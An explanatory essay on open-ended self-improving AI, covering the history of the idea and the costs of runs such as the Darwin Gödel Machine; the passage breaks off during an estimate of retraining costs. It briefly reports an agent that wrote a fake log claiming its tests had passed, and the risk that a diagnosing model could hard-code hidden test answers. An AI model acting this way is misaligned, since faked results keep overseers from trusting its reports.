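# The cost of open-ended AI self-improvement and the problem of knowing when AGI has been reached

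## What is an open-ended self-improving AI system?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that is roughly as capable as humans across the range of cognitive tasks, though researchers dispute the exact definition. In most AI work, engineers choose what to build, train it, test it, and then choose what to build next. A smaller line of research tries to automate this cycle. In an open-ended self-improving system, AI programs modify themselves or one another, and the system keeps some of the results and builds on them. The process has no fixed goal at which it stops.

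An open-ended self-improving AI system combines two ideas with separate histories. Recursive self-improvement means that a system improves its own ability to make improvements, so a gain in one round can make the next round more productive. Open-endedness means that a process keeps producing new things that someone can learn from. Either can occur alone. A program that only makes its own code faster improves itself without producing anything new to learn from, while a program that never changes its own code can keep producing novel designs. Researchers who hope to reach AGI this way want a system that does both.

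### From the intelligence explosion to the Gödel machine

The statistician I. J. Good made the classic case for recursive self-improvement in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966), which opens with the claim that human survival depends on the early construction of such a machine. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good expected this to cause an "intelligence explosion" that would leave people far behind. Collections such as organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good’s* give his conclusion as "the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that man need ever make". Vernor Vinge's essay *The Coming Technological Singularity* quotes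 the rest of the sentence, which adds the condition that the machine is docile enough to tell people how to control it.

Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build this machine within the twentieth century, but nobody did. His argument doesn't depend on that date, but it doesn't specify how long each generation of machines would take, what it would cost, or whether each successor would be harder to design than the last. The loop also starts only once a machine surpasses its designers. Later researchers dropped that condition and looked for ways a much weaker program might start improving itself.

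EURISKO, a program that Douglas Lenat wrote in the early 1980s, stored its own problem-solving rules as code that it could edit and test. According to Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026) in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, its success depended heavily on the user, who interpreted its output and pruned the bad rules by hand.

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, replaced the person with a proof. His machine, which is a theoretical design, starts with a program *p* in two parts. One part deals with the outside world and may be mediocre at it. The other part searches for proofs. A set of axioms inside *p* describes the hardware, the initial program itself, whatever the designers know about the environment, and a utility function, for instance the reward that the machine can expect from now until the end of its life:

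$$u(s, Env) = E_\mu\left[\sum_{\tau = time}^{T} r(\tau) \;\middle|\; s, Env\right]$$

Here *s* is the machine's internal state, *Env* the state of its environment, *r(τ)* the reward at step *τ*, *T* the last step of the machine's lifetime, and *E* with the subscript *μ* an average over the ways the environment may react. The searcher produces candidate rewrites, each paired with an attempted proof. When it finds a proof that running the rewrite now would yield higher utility than leaving *p* unchanged, the machine runs the rewrite. The rewrite may replace anything, including the proof searcher.

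The comparison is strict because the utility of leaving the program alone includes the better rewrites it might find later if it continued searching. A rewrite passes only if making it now has higher utility than waiting, which is the basis for Schmidhuber's claim that the machine never accepts a merely local improvement.

Some of these proofs would be short. Schmidhuber's example is a change that doubles the speed of one of the searcher's own subroutines, which is obviously worthwhile because making it takes a negligible part of the machine's lifetime. But he also notes that the machine must pass over some good rewrites however much computing power it has, because, as Kurt Gödel showed, any consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic contains true statements that it cannot prove. He adds that with limited computing power, the machine must also pass over every rewrite whose proof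 it doesn't find in time.

The search is also slow. The initial searcher gives more of its time to shorter proof-generating programs. If the programming language has *K* instructions, a program of length *l* gets a share of about *K*<sup>−*l*</sup>, so the search takes roughly *K*<sup>*l*</sup> times as long as the right program would need alone. For ten instructions and a program of length 20, that factor is 10<sup>20</sup>. The factor doesn't grow with the difficulty of the problem, and in that technical sense the search is optimal. The machine could later rewrite its searcher into a faster one, but it has to find the first rewrite using the original searcher.

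With modern AI, such a proof cannot even begin, because nobody can write down the axioms. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, give the example of a coding agent that receives a seemingly useful tool for running tests. The tool may help in one setup and confuse the agent in another, depending on the task and how the underlying model was trained. No known theory can derive the outcome from the agent's code. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, add that developers judge learning systems by noisy measurements, and they ask for statistical evidence of improvement where Schmidhuber asked for proof. Zhang, Hu and colleagues instead run the new version on a coding benchmark.

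*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) shows that, even in principle, no procedure can always tell whether a proposed successor is better than the current agent. The paper considers a "gate", a procedure that takes both programs as input, always finishes, and outputs "accept" or "reject". A program scores 1 if it halts and outputs 1 on a certain input, and 0 otherwise. If the current agent scores 0, one can construct a successor that runs the gate on itself, then outputs 0 if the gate accepts it and 1 if the gate rejects it. (A classical theorem of Stephen Kleene guarantees that a program can contain its own description in this way.) The gate is wrong either way, because the successor is no better if accepted and a real improvement if rejected. A randomized gate that errs at most a third of the time is also impossible.

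The proof needs a candidate built to defeat the gate, and Schmidhuber had already answered a similar objection by noting that a real machine handles a limited number of events in its limited lifetime. His own machine is consistent with the theorem because it accepts no change without proof, and so misses some improvements. Moser and colleagues also show that the guarantees return once the tests have a time limit and the list of candidates is finite. It is more troubling that these guarantees cover only the score on the limited test. Moser and colleagues construct a chain of updates in which every step raises that score and lowers the true one, and any system that replaces proofs with benchmarks can fail in this way.

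### What "open-ended" means

The second idea, open-endedness, comes from artificial life, a field that tries to reproduce evolution's continual novelty in a computer. Researchers there long used the term loosely. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) defines a system as open-ended, for a given observer, if what it produces is both novel and learnable.

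The definition imagines an observer who watches a sequence of artifacts (designs, game strategies, programs) and keeps trying to predict the later ones. Write ℓ(*t*, *T*) for the observer's error in predicting artifact *T* after seeing the artifacts up to time *t*. The system is novel if, however far ahead one looks, something harder to predict is still to come:

$$\forall t,\ \forall T>t,\ \exists T'>T:\quad E[\ell(t,T')] > E[\ell(t,T)]$$

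It is learnable if seeing more of the history always makes a given artifact easier to predict:

$$\forall T,\ \forall t<t'<T:\quad E[\ell(t',T)] < E[\ell(t,T)]$$

Each condition excludes systems that the other would allow. A television showing random static is learnable at first, but once the observer has worked out the statistics of the noise, nothing new appears. If someone keeps switching the television to arbitrary new kinds of noise, the observer keeps being surprised, but the earlier channels don't help predict the next one.

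Whether a system is open-ended depends partly on who is observing it. Hughes and colleagues imagine a machine that designs aircraft. A mouse would find every design new but learn nothing from it. An aerospace engineering student would find the designs new and learn from them, so the machine is open-ended for the student. An alien that already knew everything about flight would understand each design but never be surprised. It follows that a system would stop being open-ended for humans if its output became entirely beyond their understanding.

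Whether a system counts as open-ended also depends on how long it is observed. AdA, an agent that DeepMind trained in a simulated 3D world with 25 billion possible task variants, kept acquiring new skills for about a month of training before the novelty began to level off. Hughes and colleagues call such a system finitely open-ended. Nobody can verify by observation that a system is infinitely open-ended, since every observer watches for a finite time.

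By this standard AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, was open-ended for human observers, but only in Go. Foundation models (large models trained on broad data, on which other systems are built) are general, but Hughes and colleagues deny that they are open-ended, because an observer who had learned the fixed training data would eventually stop being surprised. They concede that companies retrain the models on new data and that a model can combine ideas in new ways when prompted, which makes the classification less clear. *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025) places many current systems, such as models with added memory, on a continuum between a static model and a fully open-ended agent. This seems a more useful way to describe existing systems.

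### Algorithms that generate AI

Jeff Clune, then at Uber AI Labs and the University of Wyoming, proposed using open-endedness to reach AGI in *AI-GAs* (2019). His plan is to build an AI-generating algorithm, or AI-GA, which starts from something simple and learns by itself how to produce general AI. He contrasts this with what he calls the manual path, on which researchers discover the building blocks of intelligence one at a time and some group eventually has to combine dozens or hundreds of them into a single working machine.

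Clune has two reasons for thinking that this could work. The first is the history of machine learning. Computer vision researchers initially programmed whole systems by hand, then designed only the visual features by hand and let the computer learn how to use them. From about 2012 they let networks learn everything, which gave better results. Clune expects the same to happen to the design of learning systems. The second reason is evolution, which is not intelligent but produced the human mind, so at least one algorithm of this type has succeeded. Clune acknowledges that it used an enormous amount of computation. He thought an AI-GA was somewhat more likely than the manual path to produce general AI first, though he was highly uncertain, and he expected the manual path to produce better systems in the near to middle term.

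An AI-GA needs three pillars. The first is learned architectures, where a search algorithm decides how to wire a neural network. When Clune wrote, a network found this way already held the best result on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition. The second is learned learning algorithms, where an outer training loop makes the network better at picking up new tasks. This takes a lot of compute because the outer loop has to train over many tasks and often has to work back through an entire course of learning.

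Clune considers the last pillar, generated environments, the hardest and least understood. A learner needs suitable tasks in a suitable order, and he doubts that people could ever write them all. An agent that plays against itself faces ever stronger opponents, but the game stays the same, so an agent that only plays Go won't learn to write poetry.

Clune models this pillar on how living things create niches for other living things. Gazelles create a niche for cheetahs, and cheetahs create one for the microorganisms that live inside them. Trees create niches for vines and canopy butterflies, which in turn create niches for others. Each solution creates new problems without anyone having to specify them.

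He and his colleagues built a small imitation, POET (Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer), in which simulated robots learn to cross obstacle courses. Once a robot does well enough on its course, the program copies the course and alters it slightly, with a wider gap or a taller tree stump. It discards any new course that is too hard for every robot or too easy for any of them. If it keeps the course, the robot that does best on it starts training there. Robots also transfer between existing courses, and a robot trained on one course often gets past an obstacle that had stopped the robot training on another. The program can vary only hills, gaps and stumps, so once the robots can cross every such course, they have nothing left to learn.

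Clune gives several reasons not to train directly for general intelligence instead. Doing so would require defining and measuring intelligence, which scientists and philosophers have failed to do for centuries. Even with such a measure, scores would stay flat for most of the search. He borrows an example from Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman, in which someone tries to breed human intelligence from bacteria by selecting those that do best on IQ tests. All the bacteria would score zero, so the test would give no guidance until something with roughly the mind of a child already existed.

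Worse, he thinks the score would be misleading. A search that always takes the step with the higher score tends to get stuck at a point where every further step lowers the score, even though better results exist elsewhere. Inventions, too, often come from work on something else. The microwave oven came out of work on radar, and a programme that rewarded engineers for heating food a little faster each year would not have found it.

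The bacteria example is weaker now than it was in 2019. Clune concedes that training for a chosen task can work when the learner is already close to it, and a foundation model starts much closer to human abilities than a bacterium does. A coding benchmark gives such a model a usable signal. The other two objections still stand. A coding score does not define general intelligence, and a score can rise while the thing it should measure gets worse, as in the chain of updates that Moser and colleagues constructed.

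Clune proposes that the algorithm generate an expanding set of challenges and solutions instead of working toward a target, and expects general AI to emerge eventually as the solution to some of those challenges. He argues that this approach doesn't require defining or measuring general AI because "we will know it when we see it", though whether people would recognize it is a separate question. People running a project with a target can at least report how far they are from it, but nothing inside this algorithm indicates that general AI is near or has already been reached. Clune also leaves open what should count as a good new environment, which he calls a deep and hard question, and offers some ideas for experiments.

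### What changes in each round

Three quite different kinds of system go by the name of self-improving AI, and they differ in what they alter.

A scaffold-rewriting system leaves the foundation model unchanged and edits the code, prompts, memory and tools around it. Ren and colleagues describe such changes as typically faster and easier to reverse than changes to the model. One example is the Darwin Gödel Machine. Another is the system in *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which can also edit the procedure that proposes the edits, and so comes closer to recursive self-improvement in the full sense. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues kept the models frozen and the tasks and tests fixed, and they write that their results do not yet establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement. The cost of each round is the cost of running the model to write a new version, plus the cost of testing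 that version.

A model-retraining system changes the foundation model itself, which Ren and colleagues call slower but more stable. *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* (Herrmann and Schmidhuber, 2026) describes the simplest form of the cycle, in which the system learns from its data, uses what it has learned to generate new data or tasks, and learns from those. If a language model simply retrains on its own output, its quality progressively declines, which is known as "model collapse". The system therefore has to pick out what is worth learning before it uses computing power to learn it, which Herrmann and Schmidhuber regard as an open problem. Because each round includes training, Zhang, Hu and colleagues left model retraining out of their experiments, although they envisage agents that rewrite their own training scripts.

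In a co-evolving population, such as POET, many agents and environments change together, and the improvement lies in the whole collection rather than in one central system. The cost includes simulating the environments as well as training the agents, even for lineages that produce nothing useful. Biological evolution is the full-scale example, and the only one that has produced general intelligence.

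For any of these, the total bill has a simple form. If round *n* costs *c<sub>n</sub>* and the process runs for *N* rounds, then

$$C = \sum_{n=1}^{N} c_n$$

The cost per round is the easiest part to find out, because researchers can measure it on the small systems that exist. However, retraining a model and editing its prompts have costs on different scales, and the cost may change as the system does. The number of rounds, *N*, is much harder to find out because an open-ended process has no built-in last round, and neither Good nor Clune specifies in his argument how many it would take to reach AGI. In practice, *N* is the round at which people decide to stop, so someone has to recognise when the system has reached AGI. If they recognise it late, they pay for rounds they didn't need, and if they mistakenly conclude that the system has reached it, they stop too early.

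## What does one self-improvement run cost today?

Published costs exist mainly for systems that rewrite the scaffold around a foundation model. Researchers rent the model from a company that charges by the token (a fragment of text, often part of a word), and these charges make up most of the cost of a run. The published figures range from $15 to about $22,000. The highest is for one run of the Darwin Gödel Machine, and it is also the best documented.

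### One round of the Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang, Hu and colleagues start with an archive that holds a single coding agent. The agent consists of a foundation model and two tools. One tool runs commands on a computer. The other views and edits files, although at first it can only show or overwrite whole files.

Each round begins when the program picks a parent from the archive at random, with odds that depend on how well each agent has scored and how often the search has already used it. Agent *i* has the weight

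$$w_i=\frac{1}{1+e^{-10(\alpha_i-0.5)}}\times\frac{1}{1+n_i}$$

where *α<sub>i</sub>* is the share of benchmark tasks it solves and *n<sub>i</sub>* is the number of its children that can still edit code. Its chance of selection is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. A childless agent that solves half the tasks has a weight of 0.5, about ten times that of a childless agent that solves a fifth of them. After nine working children, the stronger agent's weight is down to 0.05 and the two are about equally likely to come up.

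A separate model, OpenAI's o1, then works out what to change. It reads the parent's code, the log of a task that the parent failed, the attempted solution, and the hidden tests that the solution didn't pass. It then describes one improvement that should help on coding tasks in general, worded like the requests that programmers file on GitHub. The parent carries out this request on its own code, and the edited copy is the child. Zhang, Hu and colleagues think one agent could do both the diagnosis and the editing, but they used o1 for the diagnosis because it reasoned better than the other models available. Because o1 sees the hidden tests, it could easily cheat by having the answers written into the child's code. The researchers checked the logs and edits by hand and found no sign of this.

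The child then takes a coding benchmark, either SWE-bench or Polyglot depending on the run. Each SWE-bench task is a real problem report from an open-source Python project, and the agent has to change the project's code so that hidden tests pass. Polyglot has smaller exercises in six programming languages. On SWE-bench, a new child gets 10 tasks, then 50 more if it can still edit code. If it solves over 40% of those 60 and ranks among the top two in the archive, it gets another 140, for a total of 200.

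Finally, the program adds the child to the archive if its code runs and it can still edit code. Its score doesn't matter at this point, because a low-scoring agent can have good descendants. Some ancestors of the eventual winner scored below their own parents. The models stay frozen throughout, and the agents cannot change the rules for choosing parents, running tests and keeping children.

### What 80 rounds bought

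The SWE-bench run made 80 new agents, two at a time, in about two weeks. The best one solved 50.0% of its tasks, compared with 20.0% for the original agent. This best agent could view selected lines of a file and replace a single passage. It also made several attempts at each task and had a model choose between them.

On Polyglot, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark. On the small set of tasks that guided the search, it rose from 14.0% to 38.0%, so the gain was nearly a third smaller on the full benchmark. The 50.0% on SWE-bench also comes from a subset and may be too high for the same reason. The $22,000 run produced an agent roughly equal to OpenHands, a human-designed agent that solved 51.0% of the same 200 tasks using the same model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. OpenHands was the best open-source agent whose result the SWE-bench team had reproduced by April 2025.

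To find out which parts of the method mattered, Zhang, Hu and colleagues removed them one at a time. In one version, the original agent wrote every change, so improved agents never modified others. It reached 39.0% on SWE-bench and 28.0% on Polyglot. A second version, which had no archive and always modified the latest working agent, reached 23.0% on SWE-bench and made no progress on Polyglot. The SWE-bench runs for these two versions cost about $10,000 each. A third version kept the archive but always chose the highest scorer as the parent. It reached 39.7% on SWE-bench and 30.0% on Polyglot.

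These results support keeping an archive more strongly than they support recursion. The version without recursion achieved 19 of the full system's 30-point gain on SWE-bench for less than half the money, or about $530 a point. The other 11 points cost another $12,000, or about $1,100 each. Zhang, Hu and colleagues consider this worthwhile because the version without recursion stopped improving early, at a lower score. That is reasonable, but they gave each version the same number of rounds rather than the same budget, so the experiment doesn't show what the cheaper version would have done with another $12,000. They measured the variation between runs only on Polyglot, where three full runs averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points.

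### Where the money goes

Testing one agent on 60 SWE-bench tasks cost about $350, or nearly $6 a task. Testing all 80 agents on all 60 tasks would have cost 80 × $350 = $28,000, more than the whole run cost. Testing each agent on 200 tasks would have cost about $93,000.

Staged testing avoided much of this expense. Only 41 of the 80 new agents (51.3%) could still edit code. Testing those 41 on 60 tasks comes to $14,350. The other 39 were tested on no more than 10 tasks each, which adds at most $2,300. Together these tests make up about three-quarters of the bill. Testing each top agent on the extra 140 tasks would cost about $820, and the better agents also used more tokens than the original did, so much of the remaining quarter probably went on testing too.

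Writing the changes costs much less. Each self-edit is a single coding job, and if it costs about as much as one SWE-bench task, 80 of them come to less than $500, or roughly 2% of the total. This estimate excludes the diagnoses by o1.

The runs with parts removed were cheaper than the full system largely because fewer of their agents worked well enough to be worth testing. Only 26 of their 80 agents (32.5%) could still edit code, and testing those 26 on 60 tasks accounts for $9,100 of the $10,000 cost.

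Two findings suggest that it would be a mistake to save money by asking a model whether the work is good instead of running tests. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, a summary by the company that co-developed the system, describes an agent that wrote a fake log showing that it had run its tests and passed them. The agent later read the log and treated the result as real. In *Harness Pro*, by Pan, Feng and colleagues (2026), a model that judged the work directly caught 41.7% of the failures, while running tests that a model had written caught 83.3%.

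The cost of a run therefore depends mainly on the cost of its tests. On Polyglot, where the agents were tested using OpenAI's small model o3-mini, 60 tasks cost about $5 per agent, so testing all 80 agents in full would have cost about $400. Claude 3.5 Sonnet still wrote the edits in that run, and they may have cost as much as the tests. The $15 figure comes from *Gödel Agent* (2024), an earlier system that went through 30 rounds of self-improvement on four sets of questions in reading, mathematics and general and scientific knowledge. On the same four sets, Meta Agent Search, in which a fixed agent designs the others, cost $300. Most of the $15 went on the agent's growing record of its own history.

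### Attempts to get more for the money

*Group-Evolving Agents* (Weng, Antoniades and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to waste less of what the search discovers. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a useful tool that appears in one branch of the family tree never reaches the others. Weng and colleagues select two parents at a time and pool their records, including past edits, the log of a failed task and the test results. Each parent then uses the pooled record to write a child agent. The selection rule multiplies an agent's score by the square root of its novelty. Novelty measures how much the tasks an agent solves differ from those solved by the four agents most similar to it. The best agent drew on 17 earlier agents, compared with 9 for the best agent from their own rerun of the Darwin Gödel Machine.

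A full run cost about $13,000 on SWE-bench, where the score rose from 20.0% to 71.0%, and $1,500 on Polyglot, where it rose from 38.2% to 88.3%. The SWE-bench result looks much better than Zhang, Hu and colleagues' and cost $9,000 less, but the sharing didn't produce the saving, because the rerun of the older method cost about the same. Weng and colleagues made 60 agents instead of 80 and used a cheaper model, Claude Haiku 4.5, for the first 40. At their prices, testing 40 agents on 60 tasks with Haiku costs $4,800 and testing 20 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 costs $7,400. The total, $12,200, is close to the whole bill, which fits their statement that testing is the main expense. The same tests would have cost $22,200 with Sonnet throughout.

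The size of the improvement is also hard to judge. The run started with a weaker model than it finished with, so part of the rise may come from the change of model. The rerun of the Darwin Gödel Machine followed the same schedule of models and reached 56.7%, but the two final scores don't seem to come from the same tasks. SWE-bench Verified, the version used here, has 500 tasks. The group method's 71.0% is exactly 355 of them, while 56.7% matches 34 out of 60 and no whole number out of 500. The third-best agents are safer to compare because both their scores fit 60 tasks. The group method's scored 63.3% and the Darwin Gödel Machine's scored 48.3%, so sharing does seem to help.

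Another approach is to test fewer agents. Darzi, Balija and He (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget*, try to predict whether an edit is good before running it. Their predictor is a linear formula based on the parent's score and eight numbers computed from the text of the edit. In each round, a model proposes eight edits, and the search runs only the one with the highest predicted score. They compare this method with the selection rule of the Huxley–Gödel Machine, which chooses a parent by its test record and those of all its descendants.

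Each method got the same number of test runs, 9,280 on Polyglot, which makes the comparison unusually fair. But the predictor has to learn from examples, and collecting them used about five-sixths of its runs. The rest were enough to search only 24 new agents, compared with 144 for the Huxley–Gödel rule. The predictor still did slightly better on Polyglot, scoring 65.2% against 64.0% with Sonnet 4.5 and 28.4% against 25.7% with the older GPT-4o. On HumanEval+, a set of short Python problems, the two methods were level when using Sonnet 4.5. With GPT-4o, the predictor led by 1.9 points, but the 95% interval was −0.9 to 4.7, so the difference could be chance.

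Predicting edits made each new agent more useful, but the cost of training the predictor offset the savings. A longer search would spread that cost over more rounds, but it might also make the predictor less accurate, since Darzi and colleagues fit it only once, at the start, and later agents would look less and less like the examples it was trained on.

A run might also save money for later runs if it learned something reusable about how to improve agents. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues tested this with Hyperagents, in which the part that proposes changes is open to editing too. They first ran the system on reviewing research papers and designing rewards for simulated robots. They then took the improved change-proposing part and gave it 50 rounds on a new job, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. It raised the score from 0 to about 0.62, where 1 would be perfect agreement with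 the human graders. The original change-proposing part typically got nowhere in 50 rounds. (The starting scores of zero reflect answers in the wrong format, so some of this gain is learning how to fill in the form.)

The advantage was much smaller in a longer run. After 200 rounds in which the part that proposes changes could keep improving, systems that started from transferred agents scored 0.640 and those that started from scratch scored 0.610. The difference wasn't statistically significant. Reuse seems to save early rounds without clearly raising the level the system eventually reaches.

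The table compares these runs. The testing costs marked as estimates assume that 60 tasks cost $5 and that every agent took a full test.

| Run | New agents | Models taking the tests | Cost | Score at start and end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine, SWE-bench | 80 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | about $22,000 | 20.0% to 50.0%, on a subset |
| Group-Evolving Agents, SWE-bench | 60 | Haiku 4.5, then Sonnet 4.5 | about $13,000 | 20.0% to 71.0% |
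| Darwin Gödel Machine, Polyglot | 80 | o3-mini | tests at most $400 (estimate) | 14.2% to 30.7%, full benchmark |
| Hyperagents, Polyglot | 80 | same settings as above | tests at most $400 per run (estimate) | 8.4% to 26.7%, full benchmark, median of five runs |
| Group-Evolving Agents, Polyglot | 40 | Haiku 4.5, then Sonnet 4.5 | about $1,500 | 38.2% to 88.3%, on a subset |

Ranking the rows by dollars per point gained would be misleading, because the models differ by up to a year of progress and start from different scores, such as 8.4% and 38.2%. The closest match is on Polyglot, where the Darwin Gödel Machine and Hyperagents used the same settings. Hyperagents, the more flexible system, gained about as much as the specialised Darwin Gödel Machine.

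### The cost of using the result

A finished agent also costs money every time someone uses it, and self-improvement can raise this cost. Making several attempts at a task and checking each one raises the score but uses more tokens. Pan and colleagues give the example of an earlier method, RHO, which raised the share of tasks solved on SWE-Bench Pro (a different benchmark from SWE-bench Verified) from 59.0% to 80.0% and the average cost per task from $1.88 to $2.68. The cost per solved task, which is the average cost divided by the success rate, rose slightly, from about $3.19 to $3.35.

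HarnessPro selects scaffolds for low cost as well as high scores. It keeps up to three at a time, a cheap one, an expensive one and one in between, and develops all of them further. The scaffolds it found estimate how much effort a task needs and set a limit. In one setting on Terminal-Bench 2, a benchmark of command-line tasks, the scaffold sends the agent a reminder to avoid repeated checks after 14 tool calls, sends an instruction to finish after 26, and blocks further calls after 44. On SWE-Bench Pro, the expensive version solved 80.7% of tasks at $2.44 per solved task, and the cheap version solved 72.3% at $1.11.

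These figures cover only the use of the finished scaffold, not the search that produced it. The middle version costs $1.26 per task, $0.62 less than the unmodified scaffold. If finding it had cost as much as the Darwin Gödel Machine's run, the savings would pay for the search after about 35,000 tasks. That is a lot of tasks for a research group, but perhaps not for a company with many customers.

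### Why cheaper tokens may not mean cheaper runs

Zhang, Hu and colleagues expect methods like theirs to become more affordable as models improve and computing gets cheaper. For a fixed set of tasks that is plausible. But the price of a token is only one part of the testing bill, which is roughly

$$C_{\text{test}} \approx A \times m \times k \times p$$

where *A* is the number of agents, *m* the number of tasks each one takes, *k* the tokens used per task and *p* the price per token. If *p* falls by half and *k* doubles, nothing changes.

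The number of tokens used per task varies widely. Weng and colleagues paid about six times as much for a SWE-bench task as for a Polyglot task with the same model. Pan and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 cost $0.89 per task on Terminal-Bench 2 and $2.65 on ProgramBench, where the agent has to reconstruct whole programs.

A model that is cheap on one job can be expensive on another. In the same experiments, GLM-5.2 cost $1.17 per task on SWE-Bench Pro, compared with $1.88 for GPT-5.5. On ProgramBench, GLM-5.2 cost $11.34 per task, more than four times as much as GPT-5.5. Each model's prices were the same on both benchmarks, so the reversal must come from how much text the models read and wrote.

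Testing an agent on 60 SWE-bench tasks cost $350 with the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and $370 with Sonnet 4.5, which came out eleven months later and solved more tasks. With Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, the test could be run for $120. But a project that aims at ever more capable agents will probably want the best model available, and will also need harder tasks once its agents have solved most of the old ones. Both needs offset savings from falling token prices.

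Smaller improvements also take more tasks to detect. An agent that solves half of 60 tasks has a score with a standard error of about 6.5 percentage points, so a real improvement of 2 points would be indistinguishable from chance variation. Halving the error takes four times as many tasks. Reducing it to 1 point takes 2,500 tasks, or about $15,000 per agent at $6 a task. Early in a run, the improvements are large enough to detect with a small test, but a run that continued for hundreds of rounds would need more expensive tests just to show whether it was still making progress.

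HarnessPro is evidence that *k* can also go down. Its middle version cost less per task than the unmodified scaffold and solved a third more tasks. Such savings have a limit because a hard task needs some minimum amount of reading and checking, but that minimum may be well below what current agents use.

### What the bills leave out

The $22,000 covers one run. With the two $10,000 comparison runs, the main SWE-bench experiment cost about $42,000, excluding the preliminary runs the team used to set its 40% threshold. Repeating the experiment three times, as the team did on Polyglot, would have cost well over $100,000.

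The bills also exclude the cost of human labor. Zhang, Hu and colleagues point out that companies pay expert engineers to build the leading coding agents by hand, so an automated search could be cheaper overall. But researchers had to build the search too, and people wrote and checked the benchmark tasks. The search also sometimes needs researchers to adapt it to a new kind of task. When Zhang, Zhao and colleagues applied the unmodified Darwin Gödel Machine to paper review, its median score was zero. After they adapted it by hand, it scored 0.590.

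The largest cost left out is training the underlying models. Token prices presumably recover some of it, but they spread it over all of a company's customers, so a research team that rents a model for two weeks pays only a tiny share. The Polyglot results show most clearly how much the run depends on the underlying model. The best evolved agent solved 30.7% of the full benchmark with o3-mini. When Zhang, Hu and colleagues gave the original, unimproved agent Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead, it solved 32.0%. Switching models therefore helped more than self-improvement had over 80 rounds, and with the better model, the evolved design scored only 1.3 points higher than the original. On SWE-bench the evolved design was still valuable after a change of model, raising the score with Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 19.0% to 59.5%. But in both cases another company had already paid to train the stronger model.

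## What would it cost to train a new model in every round?

If a loop changes the foundation model itself, its operator can't leave the cost of training to another company. Every round requires paying for training, training data, and tests that show whether the new model is better. Nobody has published the cost of running such a loop at the scale of a leading model, so any estimate has to combine results from small experiments with AI companies' spending on computing. On the assumptions below, eighty large training runs would cost about $56 billion, and the research around them could bring the total to several hundred billion.

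### What a round has to pay for

*Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) lists the stages that a system repeats in every round. The system generates or collects data, selects the useful part, scores it, trains on it and tests the result.

Generating training data is expensive because the system throws most of it away. A common method has the model attempt each problem many times and keeps only the correct answers. In one experiment that Yang and colleagues cite, making 250 attempts per problem instead of one raised the share of SWE-bench Lite problems solved at least once from 15.9% to 56%. For 100 problems, one attempt at each solves about 16, or one for every six attempts. The next 24,900 attempts solve about 40 more, or one for every 620. A model has the most to learn from problems it can barely solve, and those take about a hundred times as many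 attempts to solve.

Scoring can take as much computing as generating, since many systems use a second, often larger model to judge every candidate answer. Some methods of selecting data also run the model over the entire pool before training on a small part of it. Yang and colleagues report that once researchers count this computing, simpler methods such as comparing the wording of texts almost always give better results for the computing used.

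Testing adds to the cost of training. *Phantom Gains* (2026) describes an audit that checked whether apparent gains from self-improvement methods were real. For each method, the audit gave four versions of a model 1,163 problems and took 128 answers to each, or about 600,000 answers in all. The training took roughly 270 steps. Sampling answers was the main cost, as it was for the Darwin Gödel Machine, but the three main audits cost only $1,465 in total.

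Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RSI Arena*, ran two rounds of something close to a retraining loop. They gave ten AI agents, each powered by a different company's model, the same raw language model from Nvidia and told them to turn it into the best assistant they could. The raw model had already been through pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. The agents did the post-training, which makes the model usable. In the first round, each agent had six days and 1,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is an hour's use of one AI chip). People then compared the assistants' answers and voted on them. For the second round, each agent got those votes, three more days and about 500 more GPU-hours.

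The whole study used about 13,000 GPU-hours, which would have cost about $47,000 at cloud prices. Very little of that computing time went into the final version of each model. In the second round, the agent running on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra used 132 GPU-hours, and it reported that the training that produced its final model took 0.8 GPU-hours. The agent running on Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro reported about 55 GPU-hours of training and 175 of testing.

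Using more of the budget didn't reliably produce a better model, either. The agent running on Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash stopped after 19 GPU-hours in the first round, and people preferred its assistant to those of two agents that had used about 1,000 each. In the second round, eight of the ten models moved closer to Nvidia's finished assistant in people's ratings, adjusted for length and formatting. On benchmarks, the median model closed only another 2% of the gap between the raw model and Nvidia's assistant.

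These agents were improving a fairly small model, not building their own successors, and Nvidia had already paid for the pre-training. *ImproveAnyTask* (2026) uses an even smaller loop, limiting each run to eight chips for 24 hours or three rounds, whichever ends first. A run therefore takes at most 192 chip-hours, which cost less than $400 at $2 per chip-hour. A loop that trained a leading model from scratch would need about two million times as many chip-hours in every round.

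### Eighty final runs

Researchers measure training in FLOP, single arithmetic operations on a computer. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, convert FLOP into dollars with this formula:

$$\text{cost} = \frac{\text{FLOP}}{\text{peak FLOP per second} \times \text{utilization} \times 3600} \times \text{price per chip-hour}$$

Utilization is the fraction of a chip's maximum speed that it achieves in practice, and 3,600 converts seconds into hours.

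Suppose every round trains a model with 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. That is about five times the 10<sup>26</sup> or so that Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, gives for recent leading models. The run is large but not extreme, because Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks computing trends, finds that the computing used in the largest runs has grown four to five times a year.

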